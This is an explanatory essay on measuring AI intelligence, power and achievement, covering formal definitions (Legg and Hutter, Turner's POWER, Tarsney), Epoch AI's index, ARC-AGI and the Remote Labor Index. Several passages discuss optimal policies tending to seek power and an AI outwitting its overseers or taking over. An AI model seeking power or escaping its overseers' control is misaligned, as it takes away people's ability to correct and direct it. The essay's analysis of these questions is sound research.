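Legg and Hutter imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. The agent's policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has seen so far. The environment, μ, is the rule that determines how likely each response is. The goal has no symbol of its own because μ already includes the rewards the agent seeks.

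They then define the value V of a policy in an environment:

V(π, μ) = the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, which is never more than 1

V is the total reward an agent following π can expect to collect in μ. The r's are the rewards in successive rounds. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, which keeps the total finite.

In one of the paper's examples, somebody tosses two coins and a player guesses the number of heads. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and a correct guess pays 0.1. Fair coins show exactly one head half the time, so the policy "always guess one" has a value of 0.5, and "always guess two" has a value of 0.25. If the coins have heads on both sides, the first policy is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. Only the coins have changed, so V describes an agent and a situation together, and a high V could be due to either.

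### Averaging over every environment

To get a number for the agent alone, Legg and Hutter add up its values in all the environments that a computer could simulate, and call the result universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every computable environment μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The universal intelligence of a policy, Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), is the weighted sum of its values in every possible environment. Each environment's weight is 2^(−K), which shrinks as K grows.

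K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity because a program usually has to spell it out in full. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

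The sum needs unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because intelligence tests already reward people for preferring simple explanations. Nearly everyone says that 10 comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments that carry the most weight.

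The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has a very high V in chess but a low V almost everywhere else, so its universal intelligence is very low. A crude program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can learn something in many environments. A program that remembers two steps back scores higher than that, and one that also plans two steps ahead scores higher still.

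Υ(π) sums over environments, so it doesn't depend on which one the agent is in. This solves the problem that the example of the ten billion dollars from Bill Gates raises for the informal definition. The money changes the person's environment but not their policy, so Υ stays the same. Success in our world, by contrast, is V(π, μ) for the one environment we live in. A forecast of what an AI system will do is a claim about that single value, and a high Υ is only indirect evidence that this value is high.

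However, the formula does not separate skill from knowledge. A policy includes everything the agent knows at the start, and Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether the policy works by a clever algorithm or by looking up answers in an enormous table.

### Twenty $10 notes

Legg and Hutter illustrate the gap between intelligence and success with a game. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?" If you answer yes, he gives you the note, and if you answer no, he keeps it. Then he points to the next one. You might experiment a little, but by the thirteenth note you would have settled on yes. You do not know that he will shoot you if you say yes to the thirteenth note. A very dim player who had not noticed the pattern might say no to it and survive.

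Saying yes is the intelligent choice given what you know, even though the dim player succeeds. Universal intelligence still gives the higher score to saying yes because of how it weights the two games. If the rewards are scaled so that the twenty notes are worth 1 in total, each note is worth 0.05. Refusing the thirteenth note loses 0.05 in the ordinary game without a gun, and accepting it loses at most 1 in the game with the gun. If the game with the gun takes ten more bits to describe, it has 1/1,024 of the ordinary game's weight, and the weighted gain from saying yes is about fifty times the weighted loss.

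That result depends on the ten bits. If describing the gun took only four extra bits, its relative weight would be 1/16, and saying no could come out ahead. The number of bits depends on the language used to write the descriptions.

### Who chooses the weights

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and offer universal intelligence as a definition, not a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, because nobody can fully check whether a sequence meets that definition either.

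*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) approximates the definition with a usable test. Legg and Veness generated environments by stringing together random symbols in a toy programming language that has only eight commands. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so they automatically get more weight, and the agent's score is its average reward. Legg and Veness gave each environment 1,000 steps of computation per turn and discarded those that ran over. About 90% of the programs stayed within the limit.

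The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. K is the length of the shortest program on some reference machine, a computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many such machines. Changing the machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. But K is in the exponent of each weight, so a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

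Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how strongly an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, has the highest possible universal intelligence on its own reference machine. But one can build an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts with the action AIXI would choose, and the maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. If a different reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 on that machine, while any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999. With a related construction, Leike and Hutter made the policy "do nothing" score almost as high as any policy can. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

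They designed these machines to cause problems and say that people should regard them as unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. One could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but somebody would have to choose that machine. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness agreed about agents as powerful as AIXI, provided the agents can practise before the test, but thought the choice matters for more limited ones. A machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour agents good with lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour agents good with logical rules.

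The same paper by Leike and Hutter also shows that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. If two agents ever act differently, someone can write an environment that leads them to that point and then rewards only one of them. So without some view about which environments matter, nobody can say that a chess champion is a more able agent than a program that presses keys at random.

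This is less damaging in practice than it sounds, because people who argue about AI do have such a view. They care about laboratories, offices, markets and computer networks, and hardly at all about worlds where good sense leads to bad results. But universal intelligence gives those places little weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, probably too few to describe a power grid.

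Legg and Veness suggested that any complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge would count in proportion to how likely an agent is to meet it. That would make the score much more relevant to forecasts. It would also make the score depend on the agent's situation again, because how well an agent copes with our world's challenges depends on what our world is like.

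### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky took a different approach to the same problem. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he measured how well an agent steers events by how small a target it hits:

optimisation power = log₂(N ÷ n)

Here N is the number of possible outcomes, and n is the number that the agent would like at least as much as the one it got. Optimisation power is the number of times one has to halve N to get n. If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent gets its favourite, it has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. If it gets its 32nd favourite, it has exerted 5 bits.

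Money still passes for intelligence here, as it does under the informal definition, so Yudkowsky added a second step in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, which he published on 28 October 2008. To get from optimisation power to intelligence, he divided it by the resources the agent used, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that had gone into building the agent:

intelligence = optimisation power ÷ resources used

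Dividing optimisation power by resources can easily overcorrect for differences in wealth. Suppose a rich agent spends $1,000,000 and exerts 12 bits of optimisation power, while a poor agent spends $1,000 and exerts 8 bits. The rich agent exerts more optimisation power, but the poor agent scores nearly 700 times higher per dollar. If the poor agent then gets $1,000,000 to spend and reaches 13 bits, its score per dollar collapses, although it has the same mind and now outperforms the rich agent. The ratio penalises agents that work on a large scale, because the first thousand dollars usually achieves more than the last.

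A comment under *Economic definition of intelligence* on LessWrong argues that something is a resource to an agent only if spending it means giving up another use the agent values, so what counts as a resource depends on the agent's final goals. An agent that spends everything on its final goal had no reason to save any of it. Dividing by resources therefore makes sense for intermediate goals, such as building a bridge within a budget, but not for everything an agent cares about taken together.

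Legg and Hutter left resource limits out of their definition of intelligence, calling them "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if limited computing power is an unavoidable fact of the world, the definition need not mention it. If it is avoidable, and someone invents a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagined a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person, and argued that nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They considered efficiency important, but treated it as a separate quantity, the amount of intelligence per unit of computation.

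Yudkowsky's division and the rat seem to conflict, partly because "resources" can mean things that help an agent act, such as money, tools and staff, or things that help it think, such as computing power, brain tissue and thinking time. Legg and Hutter's definition treats resources for acting as part of the environment, so a rich agent and a poor agent are tested in the same set of environments, and their money doesn't affect the comparison. It treats resources for thinking as part of the agent, which gets full credit for whatever they let it do. François Chollet's measure of intelligence is based on another kind of efficiency, how little knowledge and experience an agent needs to learn a new skill.

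For judging risk, it is better to follow Legg and Hutter and not mark an agent down for the computing power it uses. Needing a warehouse full of chips does not make an AI that outwits its overseers any safer. Its running costs still matter because they limit how many copies people can afford to run. When two agents have different amounts of money and tools, it is usually clearer to give them the same amount and compare the results than to divide each agent's results by its resources. Someone who wants to predict what the richer agent will do next should not correct for its money, since it will spend that money.

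### Power as a property of a position

Giving two agents the same resources isolates their skill. One can also do the reverse and ask how much a position is worth whoever occupies it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined a quantity for this, which they write in capitals as POWER:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over many goals R, of [V*(s, R) − R(s)]

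The letter s is the agent's state, and a goal R assigns a reward to every state. V*(s, R) is the most reward a perfect player with goal R could collect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent did not choose that state. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much weight later rewards get, and the fraction in front keeps the answer on the same scale as the rewards. POWER is the best result attainable from a state, averaged over many goals.

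In the simplest examples, each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent stuck in a dead end gets that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there can choose the better of two rewards, which is 2/3 on average. If it can visit the second state but must come straight back each time, a very patient agent averages only 7/12, because it cannot stay in the second state.

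If an agent can choose among n states and stay in any of them, the average is n/(n + 1). Going from one option to two adds about 0.17, while going from ten to eleven adds less than 0.01. By this measure, an extra option is worth much more to an agent that has few options than to one that already has many.

A position's POWER also depends on which goals are averaged. If the only goal is to reach the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues dealt with this by considering every way of reshuffling the rewards among the states. They proved that if one position offers a copy of every worthwhile option that another offers, it has more POWER under at least half of the reshuffles in which their POWER differs.

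A perfect player can also do things that no real agent can. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win. In an appendix, they therefore replace the perfect player with the best policy the agent actually knows, and work through a small case. The agent first goes left or right. On the left, it can easily reach either of two end states. On the right there are three, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number, and nearly all the other actions lead to the third.

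With random rewards as before, an agent that acts blindly from the starting position gets an average reward of 1/2. An agent that knows everything except the two secret actions can choose among three end states and averages 3/4. An agent that knows everything can choose among five and averages 5/6. The agent's power rises with its skill even though its starting position is the same.

The ranking of the fork's two sides also changes with the agent. The right side is worth 3/4 to the perfect player but only 1/2 to the agent that does not know the secret actions, while the left side is worth 2/3 to both. So which of two positions is more powerful can depend on who will occupy it.

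### Comparing positions without knowing the goals

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asked how far one can rank positions by power while knowing almost nothing about the agent's goals. He describes a position by the range of probabilities it lets the agent give to the possible outcomes. An agent most clearly gains power when it can do everything it could before and something more. A stronger version requires the range to widen in every direction, as it roughly does with extra money or energy. Tarsney also defines looser versions of both, which consider only the shape of the range and ignore which particular outcomes the agent can influence.

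These leave many pairs of positions unranked, and Tarsney proved that no measure can rank every pair. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other three are then equally likely. In position B, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/6. An agent that likes three of the outcomes is certain to get one of them in A and has a 5/6 chance in B. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it in A and a 1/2 chance in B. Which position offers more power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

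Except at the extremes of near-absolute power and a dead end, a claim that one position is more powerful than another requires some assumption about goals, much as a claim that one agent is more skilled than another requires some assumption about environments. An agent with near-absolute power can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, so its position is at least about as good as any other for every goal.

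Tarsney's definition also makes other people part of an agent's position. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all happen to want mushrooms and green peppers, but are so meek that if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, but would lose it if a friend began to object, even though they themselves had not changed.

### Two agents in two positions

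A small table puts skill and position side by side. Suppose that an expert achieves 0.9 of what a position allows and a novice achieves 0.4. A well-equipped position allows results of up to 1.0, and a bare one allows up to 0.2. One might think of an experienced surgeon and a first-year medical student, each either in an operating theatre or on a mountainside with a first-aid kit. The simplest assumption is that the two numbers multiply:

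result = the agent's skill × the most the position allows

| | Well-equipped position (1.0) | Bare position (0.2) | Average over positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (0.9) | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Novice (0.4) | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Average over agents | 0.65 | 0.13 | |

The equipped novice gets 0.40 and the unequipped expert gets 0.18, so ranking them by results alone would wrongly rate the novice as more skilled.

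Each average on the right is for one agent across positions, and the expert's is 2.25 times the novice's. Universal intelligence also averages this way, on a larger scale and with its own weights. Each average at the bottom is for one position across agents, and the well-equipped position's is five times the bare one's. POWER in its original form assumes a perfect player, so it corresponds to the limits in the column headings, 1.0 and 0.2. If a real agent's policy replaces the perfect player's, POWER corresponds to the individual results inside the table.

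It is impossible to tell from a single result which row or column it came from. A result of 0.40 could come from a novice with every advantage or an expert in a position that allows at most about 0.44. Separating skill from situation requires changing one at a time, by putting both agents in the same position or moving one agent between positions. This is easier with AI than with people. A company can run the same model in a chat window and then with access to the company's servers, which moves the model along its row. Giving a new model the same permissions as the old one is a move up or down a column.

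Multiplying the two numbers assumes that tools amplify intelligence, which is Gloor's view in the argument about lions and tools. Under this assumption, the expert's lead over the novice is 0.50 in the well-equipped position and only 0.10 in the bare one. If a bottleneck decided the result instead, each agent would get the smaller of its skill and the position's limit. Both would then get 0.20 in the bare position, despite the expert's greater skill. The fork with the secret actions fits neither rule, because skill changed which side was better. For a question about takeover, it can also help to split the result into intelligence, knowledge and control.

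The table also assumes that agents stay in one position, whereas real agents move. Turner and colleagues note that a limited agent can gain power by improving its policy or by moving to a better position, and a skilled agent may be good at both. The expert in the bare position overtakes the equipped novice once it reaches any position that allows more than about 0.44. Whether it gets there depends on its skill and on whether the people who control the better positions let it in.

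## Measuring the cognitive ability of AI systems

The expert's 0.9 and the novice's 0.4 in that table were only illustrations. Measuring an AI system's cognitive ability requires deciding which abilities to test, what to hold fixed during the test, and whether to combine the results into one score. Any of these decisions can change which of two models ranks higher.

### Which abilities to test

The tests that psychologists already give to people are an obvious starting point. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that at least matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by finding which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten areas, weighted them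 equally, and scored two OpenAI models.

| Area (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
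| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. One reasoning question asks whether a shopper who picks up a can of mouldy crisps is likely to know that they are mouldy. Both models scored zero for memory storage, which means neither could learn something in one conversation and remember it the next day. A third of the 30-point rise came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do at all, so part of the increase has little to do with thinking better.

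Psychologists have spent decades checking what their tests measure in people, but that work can't show that the same questions measure the same thing in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this as an open question for the whole approach. McCarthy gives the example of repeating digits, a test that is informative about a child but almost worthless for a computer.

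*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, starts from a different list. Its eight basic faculties are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two faculties that combine these, problem solving and social cognition. Shane Legg, a co-author, had avoided any such list in his work with Hutter. A list of human faculties suits the new framework's narrower purpose, which is to compare AI with people.

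Burnell and colleagues want testers to write private tasks for every faculty, have an independent party check the tasks and the results, and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system's score on a faculty is the percentage of those people it outperforms. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work. So far this is mostly a plan. The paper's profiles are of imaginary systems, and good tests were largely missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest on the data-science site Kaggle to build the tests.

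François Chollet proposed in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns, and not how much it can already do. Leaving out some weights, his measure is:

intelligence = the average, over many tasks, of difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

A task counts only if the system reaches a set level of skill at it. The difficulty of generalising is the share of the solution that the system could not have taken from its practice material. Prior knowledge is the share it had at the start, and experience is the share it picked up by practising. The score for a task is the difficulty divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar game equally well, and the difficulty is 0.6 for both. A program that starts with 0.1 and picks up 0.2 scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2, while one that starts with 0.5 and picks up 0.5 scores 0.6 ÷ 1 = 0.6.

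An enormous table of ready-made answers would do well on Legg and Hutter's measure but not on Chollet's, because looking up a stored answer requires no generalisation. Chollet's measure also can't be calculated exactly, because he defined it using Kolmogorov complexity. His practical substitute is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that people can solve without specialist knowledge. In the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, the player enters an unfamiliar environment without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%.

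Learning efficiency is the best of these measures for predicting how a system will cope with something new, but it is a poor guide to what the system can do today. A model that has memorised every published way of breaking into computers could do a lot of damage without learning anything more, yet it would score low on Chollet's measure.

### What to hold fixed: knowledge, budget and tools

Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't separate skill from knowledge, and neither do most tests of AI. In *Defining intelligence* (2024), Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai suggest keeping "intelligence" for the capacity to reach goals that are new to the system, and using "achievement" and "expertise" for what it can do because it has trained on that kind of task. By these definitions, a student who gets full marks in French after five years of lessons has shown achievement, while one who works out the grammar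 of an invented language in an afternoon has shown intelligence.

This is a way of sorting test results, not a finding about today's models. Applying it requires knowing how similar the test questions are to the training material, which outsiders usually can't see. Sometimes it is still clear that a model didn't memorise the answer. For example, the AI model that disproved the Jacobian conjecture in 2026 can't have memorised the solution, because none was known.

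The computing budget also affects the score, since a model usually does better if it can think for longer. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives results for two versions of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. One version scored 54.2% at $15.72 per task, and the other scored 52.9% at $1.90, so the first cost about eight times as much for a gain of 1.3 percentage points. A ranking by score alone puts the more expensive version first, even though most people would prefer the cheaper one.

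Burnell and colleagues point out that a test of historical knowledge no longer measures memory if it allows internet searches. They still recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together and because testing the model alone would not show how the product performs. They admit that, as a result, a model seems to become more intelligent when somebody writes better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

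Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a system can seem to have an ability it lacks. They describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a system can use search to make up for unreliable recall. Similarly, a model that can read a whole codebase at once seems to remember the project, though it has to read everything again next time.

To compare the cognitive abilities of two models, testers should give them identical tools or none, but to find out what a deployed product can do, they should test it with the tools it will have. In either case, they should report the software, tools, time and budget that the model had during the test.

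A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the setup. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which in November became the first model to score 100%, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%.

Which figure better measures Astra's cognitive ability depends on what the adapted software did. If it only removed an obstacle, such as a format the model handles badly, 100% is the better estimate. If it did part of the thinking, the 100% measures the model and the software together. Comparing Astra with other companies' models is even harder. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's review of that model, which puts it ahead of Astra under equal conditions. Astra has the highest score overall, but nobody knows how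 Fable would score with a setup adapted for it.

### Whether to add the scores together

GPT-5's total of 57% depends on giving all ten areas the same weight. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system unable to retain anything could then still earn nine points for speed. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine areas shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall to 44%. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them, on the theory that a mind needs all its parts, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero.

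Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They say that equal weighting is one of many possible choices, warn that the total score could mislead, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside it.

The choice of tests in an index matters as much as their weights. *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, describes how Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, revised its index twice within a week of the launch of GPT-6 Astra. At first, Astra had 61 points and Claude Fable 5.1 had 66. After Artificial Analysis added new tests and dropped one that had become too easy, the scores were 55 and 57. Three days later it added two more tests, and the models tied at 53, though neither model had changed.

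The research organisation Epoch AI uses statistics to avoid some of these choices. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, by assuming that each one has a difficulty and a slope, and that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score about 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 about 88%. Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores it has collected. Some models have scores on several benchmarks, which links those benchmarks to one another, so Epoch AI can use the index to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even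 if they never took the same test.

The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. A 10-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they take a person. Steady progress on the index can therefore accompany exponential progress on other measures.

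Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. A week later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Extending that trend gives about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the range.

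The index also has margins of error that people often ignore. In Epoch AI's data from the end of the summer, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1. Each score was uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, so nobody could say with confidence which model was ahead.

### Why scores rise together

A single scale of cognitive ability makes sense only if scores on different tests are correlated, as they are in people. Psychologists disagree about why. Some think one general capacity lies behind every mental test. Others think each test draws on several mental processes, and scores are correlated because any two tests share some of them. Either way, the pattern was found in a single species, whose members have similar brains and childhoods. It may not hold for machines, since a system can be built for one task, as AlphaGo was for playing Go.

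Among today's general-purpose models, those that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs (1 would mean that both benchmarks put the models in the same order). The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one weighted sum of the scores on benchmarks created in 2023 or later accounts for about half of the variation in those scores, which is about as much as a single factor typically accounts for in human mental tests.

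Correlations like these can arise without any general ability. Suppose two companies each release a model every year, and testers score each model on arithmetic and translation.

| Year | Company X (arithmetic, translation) | Company Y (arithmetic, translation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |
| 2 | 40, 50 | 50, 40 |
| 3 | 70, 80 | 80, 70 |

In each year, the model that is better at arithmetic is worse at translation. But the correlation between the two skills across all six models is 0.92, because both companies improve both skills every year. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart inflates its own correlations in this way.

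Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on every task, so a developer who raises it improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them only because customers want them all and companies pay to develop each one. A small piece of evidence favours the contingent world. After the general component, the next pattern in the data is strength at tasks that involve acting on a computer, combined with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's models fit this pattern best. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and the benefits apparently did not spread to mathematics by themselves. Epoch AI thinks the heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence for the contingent world, though not conclusive.

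Other researchers have looked directly for the underlying structure and reached conflicting results. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one study of language models that found three separate factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one.

A high index score is good evidence that a model will also do well at a task nobody has trained it on if the world is deep, but weak evidence if the world is contingent. In a contingent world, forecasters have to ask whether anybody paid to develop the ability that the task requires.

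### The dispute over a single scale

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, argues that any single scale of intelligence is arbitrary. One could list every type of task, weight them and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but equally sensible weights could give a very different number. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem, because it depends on the choice of reference machine. The paper also objects to using people as the standard, because people are bad at many things too. They can't echolocate as dolphins do, for example.

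Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human minds "familiar" intelligence and AI "strange" intelligence. Image classifiers sometimes mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to see, which critics have taken as proof that the systems understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI has the other abilities that usually accompany a high IQ in people.

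*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many such disagreements to two views that researchers seldom state. Realists think intelligence is one capacity that all minds have to different degrees, so it makes sense to rank them. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of creature and its surroundings. For example, desert ants find their way home by keeping track of distance and direction, which works in a featureless desert but would fail in a forest. A realist sees the ant and a human hiker as solving the same navigation problem in different ways, while a pluralist thinks only the human observer sees a common problem.

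Realists have to say what the common capacity is, and every known way to measure it depends on someone's choice of tasks. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that pluralists risk making the term "intelligence" useless as an explanation, because if every way of coping with an environment counts, then every surviving species is intelligent. A researcher can also combine the views, for example by believing in one underlying capacity but testing each skill separately because no good universal test exists.

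The best case for a single scale is practical. One number from the index predicts a model's scores on dozens of benchmarks fairly well, and it lets us compare models from different years even after old tests have become too easy. Arbitrary weights also do little harm when scores on different benchmarks rise together, because most sensible weightings then rank the models in nearly the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this, since they say a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. On standard benchmarks, the correlations are fairly strong.

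But those benchmarks test a small and unrepresentative sample of cognitive abilities. Epoch AI picks them partly because they are widely used and economically valuable, so they tend to test the skills that companies work hardest to improve. The index is a good way to compare this year's models with last year's. It doesn't show whether AI is above or below people, because its scale is set by two AI models, and it can't settle whether a particular model can do a particular task.

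### How scores mislead

If a model has seen the test questions or close copies during training, its score is poor evidence of its ability. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes train on test questions on purpose to raise their scores, and they advise testers to rephrase the questions and check whether the score drops. Keeping questions private also helps, and Artificial Analysis raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45% over the revisions that TRT Haber describes. Even an honest developer can make scores misleading by concentrating on the skills that popular benchmarks test.

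An AI system's high score in one area also doesn't show that it is able in others. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but was bad at working out what the user wanted it to do. A psychologist can reasonably guess that a person with brilliant exam results will understand simple instructions, but with an AI system one has to check.

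Comparisons between models go wrong most often because the test setups differ, sometimes in ways disclosed only in the small print. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work. Astra ran at its "xhigh" effort setting and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had stepped in. Those nine tasks are 7% of the test, enough to move a score by a few points.

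Anthropic built safeguards into Fable that hand some requests to a weaker fallback model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks when Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Claude Fable 5. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable alone, and others counted the refusals and the weaker model's answers as part of the result. Measuring Fable alone gives the better estimate of its cognitive ability, while including the safeguards shows what a customer would get. A table that mixes the two measurements can't be used to rank the models on either one.

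## Measuring what AI systems achieve, and comparing it with their test scores

A measurement of what an AI system achieves always covers more than the model. If an AI designs an engagement ring for a client, the client's verdict depends partly on how well the model reasons, but also on whether it had 3D design software, how much time and money it could use, and whether a person corrected its work along the way. The verdict also depends on the client's own judgment, because a ring design has no answer key as a mathematics exam does.

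Two studies of the same model can therefore produce very different figures. A reader who compares them needs to know the test setup, how much human help the model had, who judged the result, and what standard the judge applied.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on projects that professionals had already finished, mostly for paying clients. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 a project. They left out projects that required talking to the client, working in a team or doing physical work, and kept 240, a few dozen of which came from outside Upwork.

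Each project consists of a written brief, the files the professional worked from, and the finished work. The projects cover 23 kinds of job, including architecture, game development, product design, data analysis and video. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. All but ten of the projects are secret, which makes it harder for companies to train models on them.

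The agent gets the brief and the files and works without help. Three people then separately compare its work with the professional's and decide, by majority, whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work they had ordered. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The judges agreed with one another 94% of the time, but nearly all the AI work was bad at first, so they could agree often just by rejecting almost everything. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex.

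| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
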